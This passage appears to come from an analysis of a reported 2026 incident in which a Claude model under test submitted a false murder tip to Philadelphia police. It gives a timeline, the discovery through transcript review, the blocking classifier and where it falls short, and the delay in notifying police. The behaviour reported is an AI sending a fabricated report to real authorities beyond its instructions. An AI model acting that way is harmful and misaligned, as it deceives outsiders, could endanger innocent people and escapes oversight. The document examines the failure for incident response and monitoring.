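Anthropic could reproduce the message and describe the blank fields, so its records evidently captured what the model had done. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the submission in the website's tip records after Anthropic told them about it. It was marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

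The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it and shuts down the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic alerts the police | 81 |
| 8 October | Anthropic and the police meet | 82 |

Anthropic says in its report that it shared the finding on 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

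Tamper evidence would have made no difference to that delay. Nobody accused Anthropic or the police of altering a record, and both records were accurate about what the model had submitted, although the submission was false. Afterwards, the records let Anthropic work out what the model had done and under what instructions, and let the police confirm that the tip had never reached investigators. But neither record stopped the tip, which did little harm mainly because it ended up in spam. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

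Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip during a review of old transcripts that began in July with cybersecurity tests and reached "lower-risk" ones last. Starting with the cybersecurity tests was sensible, since a break-in can do more damage than a web form. But the company apparently ranked transcripts by type of test. If it had also ranked them by what the model did, and put any transcript with a message to a real outsider near the top, it might have found the tip much sooner.

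Checking the form before it went out would have been even better. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks certain actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. It checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access, so a test that deliberately sent the model to live websites might not have triggered it. Anthropic has since built more tools. In its tests, they blocked every case from its October report. It has also turned off live internet access for internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

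The police were in the position of the bungalow's owners, but their notice came 81 days late. Nine of those days passed after Anthropic found the tip. The company said it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. It could have sent them the text and time of the submission on 28 September and finished the review afterwards. Those two details would have been enough for the police to find the tip.
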